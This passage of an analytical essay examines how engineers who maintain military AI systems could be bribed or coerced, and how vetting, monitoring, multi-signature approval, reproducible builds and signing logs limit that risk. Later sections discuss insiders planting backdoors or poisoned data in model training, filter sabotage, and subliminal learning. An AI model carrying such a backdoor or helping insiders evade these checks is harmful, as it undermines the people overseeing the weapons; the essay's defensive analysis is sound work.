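Secrecy makes the absence of known cases even less informative. If each successful alteration independently had a probability *q* of eventually becoming public, the chance of having heard of none after *n* alterations would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at one in ten, that chance would be 59% after five alterations but only 4% after thirty. With *q* at one in a hundred, it would be 74% even after thirty. Nobody knows *q*, but it is probably low, because armies classify their failures and, as Reese and colleagues found, hidden changes to large models are hard to detect and to distinguish from accidents of training.

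There may have been little to gain so far. IAPS thinks sabotage of AI models is unlikely while AI remains marginal to weapons development. States have previously sabotaged things that mattered more, such as nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. IAPS expects this to change as AI becomes central to weapons and their design. If it is right, the absence of cases reflects a period when few enemies had a strong reason to try, and is weak evidence of how engineers will behave once a whole force depends on their work.

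If bribed engineers had often disabled military AI systems in ways that caused obvious failures, somebody would probably have reported it by now, as the bank employee did in Brazil. The lack of reports is only weak evidence against a few alterations that have yet to be used.

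## How are these workers vetted and watched?

Governments and employers try to identify corruptible engineers before an enemy does. The best-documented system is the American security clearance, which starts with the engineer's employer. According to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, a government customer or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor the company and show that a specific contract requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the government's vetting, then examines the company's managers and owners, including parent companies and private-equity investors.

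To get a security clearance, the engineer fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators check her answers. They may look into her jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and criminal record, and interview her neighbours, friends and relatives, according to a former intelligence executive writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. An official then weighs the results against thirteen guidelines on matters such as debt, foreign influence, drinking and past handling of secrets. She may still get the clearance if she is in debt, for example if an illness caused the debt and she is paying it off.

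NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, heard in March that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. This could mean that nearly all applicants are trustworthy or that the standard is low. People who expect to fail may also choose not to apply, so it is hard to tell from this figure how many bad risks the system keeps out.

Vetting is slow. The same former executive cites a finding that the fastest 90% of new Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. Investigations have since become quicker. Those for high-risk posts took an average of 82 days between April and June 2026, not counting the paperwork beforehand or the decision afterward, according to the federal Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Congress's auditor, GAO, has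 warned that several agencies keep unreliable records of how long clearances take.

About 80% of new workers start before that wait is over, after a preliminary check of their forms, fingerprints and some records, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. The estimate covers all kinds of federal jobs and is based on data from the roughly half of agencies that reported it. An engineer who starts this way might not see any secrets at first, but she could meet the people who do.

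### Automatic alerts

Someone with a clearance used to face a new investigation every few years. In May 2026, DCSA (2026) announced that it would no longer do this for contractors. They now submit a new questionnaire every five years and undergo continuous vetting in between. GAO describes this vetting as automated checks of public and government records, which alert officials to anything that needs a closer look. In February, DCSA began to extend to more contractor staff an FBI service called Rap Back, which reports changes to a person's criminal record in real time.

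*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that about 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of all enrollees. The Performance Accountability Council says that 78% of the whole vetted workforce was enrolled by mid-2026. Most of the rest hold jobs that do not involve national security. The council still rated the government's management of personnel risk "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late. Some of the delay goes back to at least early 2024, when DCSA paused work on the computer system behind the vetting reform after missing several milestones, according to GAO.

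Alerts create work for investigators. In written testimony to a House committee, Overbaugh (2026) reported that DCSA's backlog of new background investigations had fallen to about 100,000 in January, the lowest ever. It rose again in the spring quarter, to 121,000 according to the council's main report, or more than 152,000 according to its supplement. The supplement also reports that cases arising from alerts tripled during the quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000, so whichever total is right, investigators are spending more of their time on people who already have access.

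Few of these alerts can have anything to do with spying. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter and classed 92% as low-risk and 2% as high-risk. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, calculates that continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per hundred people each quarter. If contractors are typical, the 948,000 of them produce about 43,000 such alerts a year. At the known rate of spying by contractors, one of them would begin to spy about every two years. Even at a hundred times that rate, there would be about 50 new spies a year and more than 800 such alerts for each one, and some spies would never trigger an alert.

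Continuous vetting finds some problems much sooner. Under the old system, an engineer could be arrested for fraud and keep her access until her next review, unless she or her employer reported it. But a quarrel with her manager or a generous new friend would not normally appear in a database, though a neighbour or former colleague might have mentioned it to an investigator in person.

### What each measure can catch

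A cleared company must also run its own insider-threat programme. It must appoint a senior official, train employees to recognise warning signs, monitor activity on its classified networks and report any sign of a possible insider threat to the government. In March 2026, contractors on NISPPAC announced an approved one-hour course that can satisfy the training rules in place of DCSA's five-hour one.

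The government does not always share what it knows with contractors. Contractors told the committee that a policy on sharing insider-threat information had been in development for more than three years, and an official replied that it was awaiting the intelligence director's signature. Sharing is difficult, according to Federal News Network, because companies want to know if a vetting check has turned up something about one of their engineers, but agencies want the engineer to have a chance to appeal before anyone uses that information against her.

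Honest employees also provide warning by reporting suspicious contacts. Cleared contractors sent DCSA more than 22,000 such reports in fiscal year 2025, and DCSA identified about 2,900 incidents from them, according to Executive Gov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026). The most common method, at 28%, was approaching experts, often through consulting work, peer review or conference invitations. Yanjun Xu approached the GE employee in a similar way. The targets included AI-enabled software and drones, so foreign services already seem interested in the kind of people who would maintain an automated force.

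The known cases suggest what each measure does well and where it fails.

| Measure | What it can catch | Who could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | Existing debts, lies about the past, undisclosed foreign ties | Peter Williams, a former intelligence employee who sold his company's hacking tools years later |
| Continuous vetting | Arrests, court cases, new financial trouble | Jinchao Wei, who began spying within days of a message on social media |
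| Insider-threat programme | Security violations, odd behaviour, unusual copying | Williams again, who could read the security logs and oversaw the company's investigator |
| Employees' reports | Recruiters who approach an honest engineer | Volunteers such as Adolf Tolkachev, whom no recruiter had approached |

When an employer suspects an engineer, removing her access stops her from altering the software, but she may still give away what she knows, as the cases of Brian Orr and John Rowe suggest.

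None of these measures examines the engineer's work. Someone with clean finances and no foreign friends can still put bad examples into a training set. IAPS therefore treats insider-threat programmes as one layer of protection among several, alongside access controls and tamper-proof logs. Williams's case suggests that someone outside the suspect's chain of command should read those logs.

### The polygraph

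Some agencies, including the CIA, add a polygraph test. The machine records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying produces stronger reactions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 evidence review by the US National Research Council, found that the test did better than chance when investigators asked about a specific event. The council had much less confidence in using the test to screen employees, where the examiner does not know whether anything has happened.

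The council illustrated the problem by imagining 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than it thought screening was likely to achieve. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 honest people also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 honest people fail, eight of the spies pass.

In a team of 130 engineers that includes one spy, the first setting would wrongly flag about 21 people, and the spy would still have a one-in-five chance of passing. An employer could perhaps investigate 22 people thoroughly, but it would be hard to do so without disrupting the work, and some of those wrongly flagged might leave.

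Later research has not settled the matter. The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar found in 2019 that the evidence had improved little since the council's review. A 2021 analysis of a large number of studies, by Charles Honts and colleagues, was more favourable. Both papers dealt mainly with tests about a known incident, so neither offers much support for screening. Polygraphs may still deter some applicants and persuade others to confess, even if the machine cannot tell who is lying. But an employer may trust someone too much because they passed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two tests while spying for Moscow.

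### The nuclear programme as a model

The people who handle American nuclear weapons come closest to the position of an automated force's engineers, because a few of them could do enormous harm. They need a clearance, and under the armed forces' Personnel Reliability Program a commander or other certifying official must also judge, using medical and personnel records, that each person is fit for the work. Supervisors and colleagues then have to report any change in behaviour, including drinking, depression or trouble at home. The Department of Energy runs a similar programme for staff at its nuclear weapons sites.

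The programme screens for unreliability as well as disloyalty, and it removes far more people than a search for spies alone would. According to Pentagon figures, the armed forces disqualified about 5,000 of the nearly 120,000 people in the workforce each year in the late 1970s, or roughly 4%. Drug and alcohol abuse were common reasons. These figures are old, and the nuclear force has since shrunk, so the present rate may be quite different.

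At a 4% rate, an employer would remove about five people a year from a team of 130, and more than a hundred over 20 years. On the most pessimistic rate considered earlier, the team would have only a 13% chance of containing a spy in that time, so nearly everyone removed would be loyal. Some would have been a danger for other reasons, but the removals would also leave up to a hundred former engineers who knew the system, a few of them angry. Machine-learning specialists also take longer to replace than guards.

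The nuclear programme relies on people reporting their colleagues, which works badly when those colleagues share a secret. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile-launch officers at a base in Montana, all in jobs that required certification, had shared answers to proficiency tests or known about the cheating. They were not disloyal, but their careers depended on near-perfect scores. Officers who would not report cheating might also hesitate to report a friend's unexplained money.

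Despite these faults, the nuclear programme selects people for closer attention based on what they can do to a weapon, whereas ordinary clearances depend on which secrets people can see.

### Vetting at AI companies

That difference matters most for general-purpose AI models. A company that sells an unclassified model to a drone manufacturer may have no contract that requires access to secrets, so no one would have a reason to sponsor its clearance. The engineers who trained the model could influence every drone that uses it without filling in the government's questionnaire.

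In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that most technology companies' background checks are insufficient. These checks typically cover criminal records and past employment, and can't show whether a foreign service could put pressure on an engineer. The paper suggests either extending security clearances to researchers in sensitive roles or doing parts of the clearance investigation, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. It also recommends new checks when someone's access changes, which would be useful when a researcher moves from harmless experiments to the final training of a military model.

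Its two examples are less persuasive than its general argument. The first is North Korean agents who got American technology jobs with stolen identities. A company can stop many of them by confirming who its applicants are, without interviewing their neighbours. The second is a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. Deep vetting before he was hired might have found nothing if he only decided to steal later.

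The more than 20 experts behind the paper ranked vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not include it among their ten most important priorities. Several of them work for companies that sell AI security services and disclose that they could profit from the recommendations, though the services they describe are mostly testing and monitoring, not background checks.

Outsiders can't easily judge how far AI companies are from stopping a skilled insider. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, write that "even leading developers" admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service. The only evidence they cite is a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said that its ASL-3 security standard did not cover such insiders, and that defending against them would take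 investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Other companies may be in the same position, but Anthropic's statement doesn't prove it.

OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious people both inside and outside the company. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to protecting against insider threats. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to publish and follow plans for managing the risks of models they use internally. But as Delaney and colleagues point out, these laws set no minimum standard for the plans, so a company could comply fully while promising only modest vetting.

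RAND has defined security levels for protecting AI model weights. Gekker and colleagues estimate that an AI company could reach level 3, which should stop moderately sophisticated attackers, within about a year. Protection against highly sophisticated attackers (level 4) would take two to three years. Protection against states with billion-dollar budgets (level 5) would take at least five years and require government help with counterintelligence and secure sites. An engineer recruited by a major foreign intelligence service would have the backing of such a state, so on this timetable companies will not be ready to stop that engineer before the 2030s.

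Even level 5 may not be enough, because RAND designed the levels to prevent theft. One of its main recommendations is to give fewer people access to the weights. That also means fewer people can alter them, but trainers have to keep their access because altering weights is their job. IAPS complains that nobody has produced equivalent levels for protecting a model's integrity.

Delaney and colleagues propose that companies tell regulators how they vet people for high-risk roles, how many employees they flag, and how many have each kind of access. They want this kept confidential because a malicious insider could use the details. This is sensible, but the public, and an army buying the model, may then have to trust a regulator's opinion of the company's staff.

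### Foreign-born researchers

American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, including from China. Security clearances are usually open only to citizens, though non-citizens are, rarely, granted limited access. Outside classified work, federal law generally bars employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, and restricts discrimination by citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it. A company can ask everyone in a sensitive job about foreign contacts, but questioning only the Chinese employees is a legal risk.

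Supporters of stricter checks can point to Xu's use of a Chinese student in Chicago and to the role of divided loyalties in Herbig's cases. A researcher with parents in China may also be easier for Chinese officials to reach, whatever her politics.

The spies Herbig studied were all American citizens, so these cases can't be used to show that foreigners are a greater risk. Coercion was rare among them, which is some evidence against the fear that governments routinely threaten relatives. Judging people by birthplace can also lead investigators to suspect the wrong person. A check on Williams for ties to Russia, for example, would probably have found none.

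It also drives away honest people. The Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2018 and ended it in 2022, after several cases against academics had collapsed and Asian American groups had complained of bias. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly restrictive vetting can slow research and make an employer less attractive to talented people. A company that loses its best testers this way is less able to detect an alteration by someone else. The stronger argument is for checks based on the job, which would ask a trainer from Shanghai the same questions as one from Ohio.

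### Does fear keep engineers loyal?

An authoritarian ruler can do much more to his engineers than an American employer can. The Soviet Union housed many of its nuclear-weapons specialists in closed cities, which outsiders needed permission to enter. It often barred people who had worked with secrets from emigrating, sometimes for years after they left the job. It also read their letters, controlled their housing and could execute them for treason.

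Such controls probably prevented much casual spying. An engineer who never meets a foreigner cannot easily find a buyer, and someone tempted by a few thousand dollars may decide the money is not worth her life. Wei, who risked prison for a few hundred dollars a month, might have refused if he had expected a firing squad.

The threat of punishment did not deter Tolkachev, who knew what the KGB did to spies and asked the CIA for a suicide pill in case he was arrested. The state's cruelty to his wife's family had helped turn him against it. The controls on his daily work were weak by comparison with the penalty, and his institute soon dropped the one rule that had got in his way. A ruler can easily order a severe punishment, but daily checks require thousands of ordinary people to put up with the inconvenience.

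Fear of punishment can also keep an engineer from reporting a recruiter. Recruitment often starts with a small favour or an unreported dinner, which gives her something to hide. The recruiter loses his hold on her if she can tell her security officer and expect a warning, but if she expects prison, she may decide that she is safer with the recruiter. The Tesla employee who reported a bribe had no reason to fear his own company, and his report led directly to the arrest.

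No count of spies in authoritarian states is comparable to Herbig's study of Americans, partly because those states decide which cases become public and may invent some. So nobody can say whether harsh controls reduce spying overall. They probably deter people who want money but work less well against people who hate the government, who are more numerous under an unpopular dictator.

### Refusing an unlawful order

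Watching engineers more closely also makes it harder for them to resist their employer. Suppose a minister orders a secret change that would make police drones follow opposition politicians. An engineer who objects might want to copy the order, discuss it with colleagues and take it to a court or a journalist. Monitoring software would detect an employee copying sensitive files, and a manager trained to look for insider threats could report her in good faith as disgruntled.

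A state has serious security reasons to stop an engineer from taking files, even to expose an abuse. The files may also reveal how to defeat the drones. A spy may claim to act from conscience, and a foreign agent may pose as a journalist. A state cannot run a weapons programme if every employee decides privately which secrets to keep. Good records can also protect innocent people. Trenchant dismissed a researcher during the inquiry that Williams oversaw, and logs outside Williams's control might have cleared the researcher.

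Clearances give the government power over people's careers, which officials can use to punish opinions. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The charges against him included his opposition to building the hydrogen bomb. The US energy secretary annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death. Vetting also intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong, and on their families. An engineer who thinks she could lose her job for seeing a therapist may avoid treatment, which makes her less reliable.

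Contractors in America have some protection against unfairly losing a clearance. An independent office must review the government's written reasons before the government can deny or revoke a contractor's clearance. The office's director told NISPPAC that in one year it reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 (about 9%) as factually or legally wrong. Federal law also forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing. But courts have been reluctant to review the merits of clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, and an employer can often move an engineer to other work without changing her clearance.

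Secrecy can keep workers from organising to refuse a project. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. They were able to organise because they could find out about the project and discuss it. Gekker and colleagues recommend that AI companies strictly limit sensitive information to those who need it. This would make spying harder, but it could also leave the engineer who trains a model unaware of what the police will do with it.

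A government could reduce the conflict by letting engineers report unlawful orders to a body that is independent of the minister or company concerned and has inspectors cleared to see the evidence. Delaney and colleagues suggest confidential channels for employees who think someone is trying to recruit or coerce them. The same body could hear from an engineer whose own chief executive is applying the pressure, provided the executive cannot read the complaint or dismiss the person who receives it. A dictator is unlikely to set up such a body, since he would often be the subject of the complaints.

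## Can authority be divided so that one bribed person is not enough?

Vetting and monitoring will miss some corrupt engineers, but an employer can arrange the work so that nobody can alter the machines alone.

### Two people and separate jobs

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together to carry out a sensitive step. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one officer to reach both. The Air Force also expects each officer to know the task well enough to notice if the other does it wrongly. For the 2,000 drones imagined earlier, the rule would stop a build engineer from swapping the model alone, but not two engineers who had agreed to do it. It also weakens once colleagues who trust each other start signing for work they did not watch.

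Separation of duties gives different steps to different people. The update design by Moran and colleagues, for example, lets one person write an update and another install it. IAPS suggests that separate teams build separate filters to remove malicious training data, so that an insider on one team does not learn how to get past all of them. IAPS concedes that this slows the work and concentrates power among the few researchers who know the whole process, and an enemy would presumably target them.

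Dividing authority also fails when one organisation takes on several of the separate jobs for convenience. C&M transmitted its clients' payments, and the clients had probably left their signing keys with it too, which would have let criminals who got into C&M both sign and send payments.

### Keys that nobody can carry away

A signer who can copy a private key can sell the copy, and the buyer can then sign anything without her. To prevent this, many organisations keep their keys in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures internally and never reveals the key. Manufacturers design the best ones to erase the key if forced open. A bribed signer then has to bring the briber's file to the device herself, where a colleague may see her or a log may record the signature. But the device cannot tell whether a model has been altered, so it will sign one that has.

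An organisation can require several people to unlock the device. A threshold signature goes further, because the whole key need never exist in one place. It builds on a way of splitting a secret number that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose any three of seven holders should be able to sign. A computer picks a random curve *y* = *k* + *ax* + *bx*², where *k* is the private key, and gives each holder one point on it. Three points determine the curve and therefore *k*. Two points fit every possible value of *k*, so two corrupt holders learn nothing about it. (Real schemes use arithmetic on whole numbers that wraps around at a large prime.)

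Each holder uses her own point to compute a partial signature on the update, and a program combines three of these into one ordinary signature that the drone checks in the usual way, so the holders never have to pool their points. Whoever splits the key could secretly keep a copy, so in careful schemes the holders generate their points jointly.

A manufacturer could instead store seven public keys in each drone and program it to require three separate signatures. This is simpler than a threshold scheme, and investigators can see who signed, which some threshold schemes conceal.

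### What three signatures buy

Suppose seven people can sign updates and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt. That is pessimistic, since even a hundred times the known rate for American contractors comes to only about 0.1% per person over 20 years. If any one of the seven can sign alone, the chance that at least one is corrupt is

1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8%.

If three of the seven signers must sign, the enemy needs at least three corrupt signers. If each signer independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance of exactly *i* corrupt signers is C(7, *i*) × 0.01^*i* × 0.99^(7 − *i*), where C(7, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from seven. Adding this up for *i* = 3 to 7 gives about 0.0034%, or one in 29,000, which is about 2,000 times smaller than the risk when one signature is enough.

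This assumes that the signers are independent, meaning that one person's corruption doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If there is also a 1% chance that a single pressure corrupts the whole team, such as an order from a shared boss, the risk becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000034. That is about 1%, nearly all of it from the shared pressure.

The table repeats the calculation for other rules. Its last column assumes that each signer is independently ill, travelling or otherwise unavailable 10% of the time.

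| Signatures required, out of seven | Chance that enough signers are corrupt | Same, with a 1% shared pressure | Refusals that block an update | Chance that too few signers are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7 | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 1.2% | 6 | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 0.0034% | 1.0% | 5 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 4 | 0.3% |
| 5 | Under 0.000001% | 1.0% | 3 | 2.6% |
| 7 | Under 0.000001% | 1.0% | 1 | 52% |

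Signers who share a boss can all be pressured at once, so requiring more than three signatures adds almost no protection and keeps raising the chance of missing an urgent repair. An employer who already requires three would do better to find signers with different bosses than to add a fourth.

Requiring more signatures also forces the enemy to approach more people, any of whom may report him, as the Tesla employee reported his recruiter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one person in ten accepts a bribe, half report it, and the rest refuse and keep quiet. The chance of winning one recruit before anyone reports is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 17%. The chance of winning three is at most the cube of that, about 0.5%. An enemy who has recruited two of the three signers he needs has taken most of the risk and still cannot sign anything.

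### The Walker ring

John Walker's arrest in 1985 showed the US Navy how much damage one trusted person could do. Walker handled the settings, or keys, for the Navy's cipher machines. USNI News (2014) says he began spying in October 1967, when he was a watch officer at a submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. He photocopied a document and took the copy to the Soviet embassy in Washington the next day. CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* reports that his ring enabled the Soviet Union to decipher secure Navy messages from 1967 to 1984.

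Walker later recruited a close friend, his brother and his son, and made about $1 million, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History Calendar* (2024). The friend was Jerry Whitworth, another Navy communications specialist, who kept supplying secrets after Walker retired. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that of the four men, Walker and Whitworth had access to the most damaging material, including encoding machines and their keys.

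Schneier's blog post *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* discusses a thesis in which Laura Heath, a US Army major, asked why the system that carried the Navy's orders to its ships was so defenceless against one sailor acting alone. The Navy investigated the people who handled encryption keys, restricted access to the keys and audited them. But Heath wrote in her abstract, quoted in *Masters thesis analysis of spy case* (2005), that the investigations were cursory and often late, that far too many people had access, and that the audits could not have detected copying even in theory. Walker photocopied the key lists, so an auditor who counted them afterwards would have found none missing.

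Heath also found that the Navy's system divided responsibility for security among many organisations, which left gaps between them. Separation of duties works when nobody can finish the job alone, but dividing the work makes spying easier if each office assumes that another is checking.

The Navy began with modest changes in June 1985. It planned to cut the number of people with access to classified material, told commanders to evaluate their security officers personally, and began random briefcase checks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*. A commission under General Richard Stilwell then examined security practices more widely. A commenter on Schneier (2005), who said he had served in naval cryptology, recalled that two-person control of cipher material also followed the arrest and was very hard to schedule. His account is unverified,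 but it is plausible for a ship with few qualified people.

A second person in the room would probably have made Walker's early copying much harder. This safeguard might have helped less later, because he found accomplices among people close to him. Friends or relatives also recruited some of the later spies in Herbig's study, so his method was not unusual.

An accomplice of this kind undermines the calculation for seven signers. Suppose one signer turns corrupt and has a one-in-five chance of persuading each of the other six. The chance that at least two join him is 1 − 0.8⁶ − 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or 34%. Multiplying this by the 6.8% chance of having a corrupt signer gives about 2.3%, nearly 700 times the risk with independent signers. So signers should ideally not be friends, work in the same office or choose their own successors. None of the three men Walker recruited turned him in; his wife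 Barbara did, according to The Week's *The quiet death of America's worst spy*.

### A key ceremony in public

ICANN, a non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the internet's root key through its IANA staff and has tried hard to find signers who are independent of ICANN and of each other. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Signatures protect these translations from forgery, and the root key is at the top of the chain of signatures.

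IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that holds the key and to stay while it is active. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Rebuilding the device's secrets from a backup requires shares held by five of seven other outsiders, and IANA checks every year that these people still have their shares.

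The ceremonies take place about four times a year, and anyone can watch online. Each officer has a key to a deposit box that contains a smartcard. Opening the box also takes a second key, held by the staff member running the ceremony. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), that staff member may enter the building's outer areas alone but needs a witness in the ceremony room and the safe room. The policy sets the PIN for every smartcard to 11223344, so security depends on the locks and the people in the room, not the PIN.

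The ceremony makes it hard to use the key in secret, because a forger would have to deceive or corrupt several people from different organisations in front of cameras and an auditor. IANA (2026) reports that the latest audit was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions. But an officer who watches the screen still relies on the equipment and software to carry out the steps in the script.

The arrangement became difficult to carry out in 2020. The Register (2020) reports that ICANN postponed a ceremony that February because it could not open a safe. Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. According to ICANN's *Minutes* (2020), only three of the seven officers for the Virginia site lived in the United States, and only two of those could attend on the planned date. Without new signatures, checks on domain names would have started to fail around the world in July.

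ICANN chose to hold a signing ceremony with its own staff, which it had designed the sites to allow in a disaster. Its last resort was to stop signing and ask network operators everywhere to turn off the checks, which risked widespread outages. Kühne, writing for the internet registry RIPE NCC, reports that four officers handed their credentials to IANA staff so that the staff could act for them. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that each credential went to a different staff member and that the officers took part remotely.

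According to undated slides hosted by Registro.br, Brazil's domain registry, ICANN cannot sign without three of the seven officers. In April 2020 it signed with none of them in the room. The officers had consented and an auditor was watching, so nothing suggests abuse. But the staff who stood in for them all worked for ICANN, so the signers at that ceremony were largely not independent of it. The Register also reports that ICANN had considered drilling open the officers' deposit boxes. The officers can make misuse of the key easy to notice, but they may not be able to prevent it if the people who own the building are determined to go ahead.

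In 2020, ICANN also signed nine months of material at once instead of three. Nobody had to travel again that year, but the officers also had no further chance to object. A ruler facing a real or invented emergency could likewise ask his signers to sign further ahead than usual.

Replacing a compromised root key would be slow because every computer that checks signatures has to receive the new public key. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) reports that the DNS root key was first replaced only after eight years. The second replacement was on 11 October 2026, about 21 months after the new key first appeared on the root servers. ICANN then reported that the switch had gone as planned but said it was looking into reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry.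 A government has more control over its own drones, but those at sea or abroad could still accept a stolen key weeks after the government discovered the theft.

### Who would want a veto?

A rule that requires three of seven signatures also lets any five signers block an update by refusing to sign. An enemy may find it easier to persuade signers to delay than to sign something harmful, because delay looks like caution and usually breaks no law. The enemy could also prevent five signers from reaching the signing ceremony, much as the pandemic did.

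A ruler might accept the risk of a joint refusal if he fears a single traitor more. He would probably choose a low threshold and appoint signers whose careers depend on him. But that gives them a shared boss, and the calculation above shows how much protection he loses as a result. The signers who best protect him from foreign bribery have separate employers and loyalties, and they are also the most likely to refuse him. Their veto protects nobody if he can replace them whenever they use it.

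The public has more reason to want independent signers, particularly for changes to whom the machines obey or may target. Courts, opposition parties and the legislature could each appoint some. These signers could have leverage if the machines' authority expired unless they renewed it. A ruler who wanted to misuse the force could then not simply wait for his critics to give up, but an enemy who prevented the renewal could disarm the country. The root key's signatures expire in this way, under a policy that normally forbids expiry dates more than 180 days ahead.

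Giving each of five signers a veto over every update would be dangerous, because an enemy could keep exploiting a flaw while they argued about the repair. A government could require two signatures for repairs and five for changes to the machines' targets. But somebody would then have to classify each update, and a corrupt official could label a change of targets as a repair.

### Rebuilding the software and logging every signature

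Signers need some evidence about what they are signing. For ordinary software, they can ask a second team to rebuild the program from its source code. If the build is reproducible, both teams should get identical files, so a difference suggests that someone interfered with one of the builds. Making builds reproducible takes work, because details such as the date often end up in the finished file, but the Debian operating system's volunteers have done it for most of their software.

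In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, hackers altered the company's network-management software while it was being compiled, and the company signed the result and sent it to thousands of customers. A second build on separate computers would have produced a different file, so comparing the two could have revealed the change. The comparison would not have helped if the malicious lines had been in the source code, or if both builds had used the same corrupted tools.

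A signing log records every signature in a list that nobody can quietly edit. Each new state of the list depends on the hashes of all earlier entries, so removing one would change every later state. Website security certificates are already logged this way. In 2015 Google found in public logs that Symantec, a company that issued certificates, had issued one for google.com without permission. Symantec said its staff had been testing, and dismissed some of them.

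Logs reveal abuse only afterwards, which may be too late if a drone installs an update within minutes. A manufacturer could have its drones accept only logged updates and wait a day before installing them, with a faster route for emergencies. The armed forces would not want to publish the updates, but they could publish their hashes. Publishing hashes would reveal when updates happened, but it would also let a cleared parliamentary inspector later demand the file behind each one, and the forces could not substitute another file without changing the hash.

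### Approving weights that nobody can read

The calculation for seven signers assumes that an honest signer would refuse a bad update. But none of the signers can read a model's weights, and if they all rely on the same test report, their signatures add little protection. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a trainer has planted a backdoor, and the tests miss half of all backdoors. The chance of a bad update is then 0.5%, whether one honest person signs or seven do. This is about 150 times the risk calculated for an update that needs three corrupt signers.

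The signers could divide the evidence among themselves. One could examine the training data, another could repeat the tests, and a third could confirm that the model in the package is the one that passed. Every one of them would then have to approve, because under a three-of-seven rule, three others could approve the package over the objection of the only person who had examined the data.

IAPS recommends that developers sign each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some stage of training, along with a record of its data sources, settings and test results. It also recommends that several people authorise a model before release, and that someone independent confirm that the released model matches the signed, approved checkpoint. These measures would expose anyone who swapped the model after testing, but not a trainer who had altered it before the first signature.

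Records of where training data came from help the signer who examines the data. IAPS suggests recording the source and date of internet material and, for AI-written text, which model wrote it. Recording the model matters because of subliminal learning, in which a model trained on harmless-looking text from another model can pick up that model's hidden traits if both were developed from the same original. A reviewer could read every word and find nothing wrong, but the record would show that the text came from a suspect model.

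These records matter most for material added after filtering. According to IAPS, the 250 documents in Anthropic's backdoor experiment contained about 287,000 words and word fragments. If a filter removed 99.9% of malicious text, an outsider would have to plant about 287 million to get that many through. An insider who could add files after the filter would need only the 287,000. IAPS therefore proposes that several people authorise any change to a dataset, and that developers keep the data on storage that nobody can overwrite.

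With independent testing, signers rely less on a single report. IAPS considers tests that only observe a model's behaviour inadequate for finding backdoors, and says that examining the weights can often reveal backdoors that those tests miss. A developer can also test its data filters by secretly planting known malicious samples in the training data. If a filter suddenly lets them through, it may have been sabotaged.

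Developers have made the most progress in adopting the measures closest to ordinary software, such as NVIDIA's signing of its models, and less in adopting protection during training. IAPS calls every approach it examined "significantly underdeveloped", and notes that many of them slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. In 2026, the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues still listed tamper-resistant hardware for model weights, and protocols for auditing AI companies, among the ten most important things to develop. An army that wanted seven well-informed signers for a large model would therefore have to develop part of the process itself.

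Authority could also be divided among the machines. IAPS suggests buying AI systems from several developers and using them to check each other's work, so that corrupting one company would not be enough. For example, a drone might fire only if models from two different companies identified the same target. An enemy would then have to bribe people at both companies, unless both had bought their training images from the same supplier.

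## Are a few engineers easier to turn than many soldiers?

Even when an employer divides authority well, an enemy needs to recruit only a few people from a workforce of perhaps a few hundred, whereas corrupting an army might take thousands of recruits. This could make the enemy's job much easier or much harder, depending on how well the ruler guards those few hundred people.

### One recruit instead of thousands

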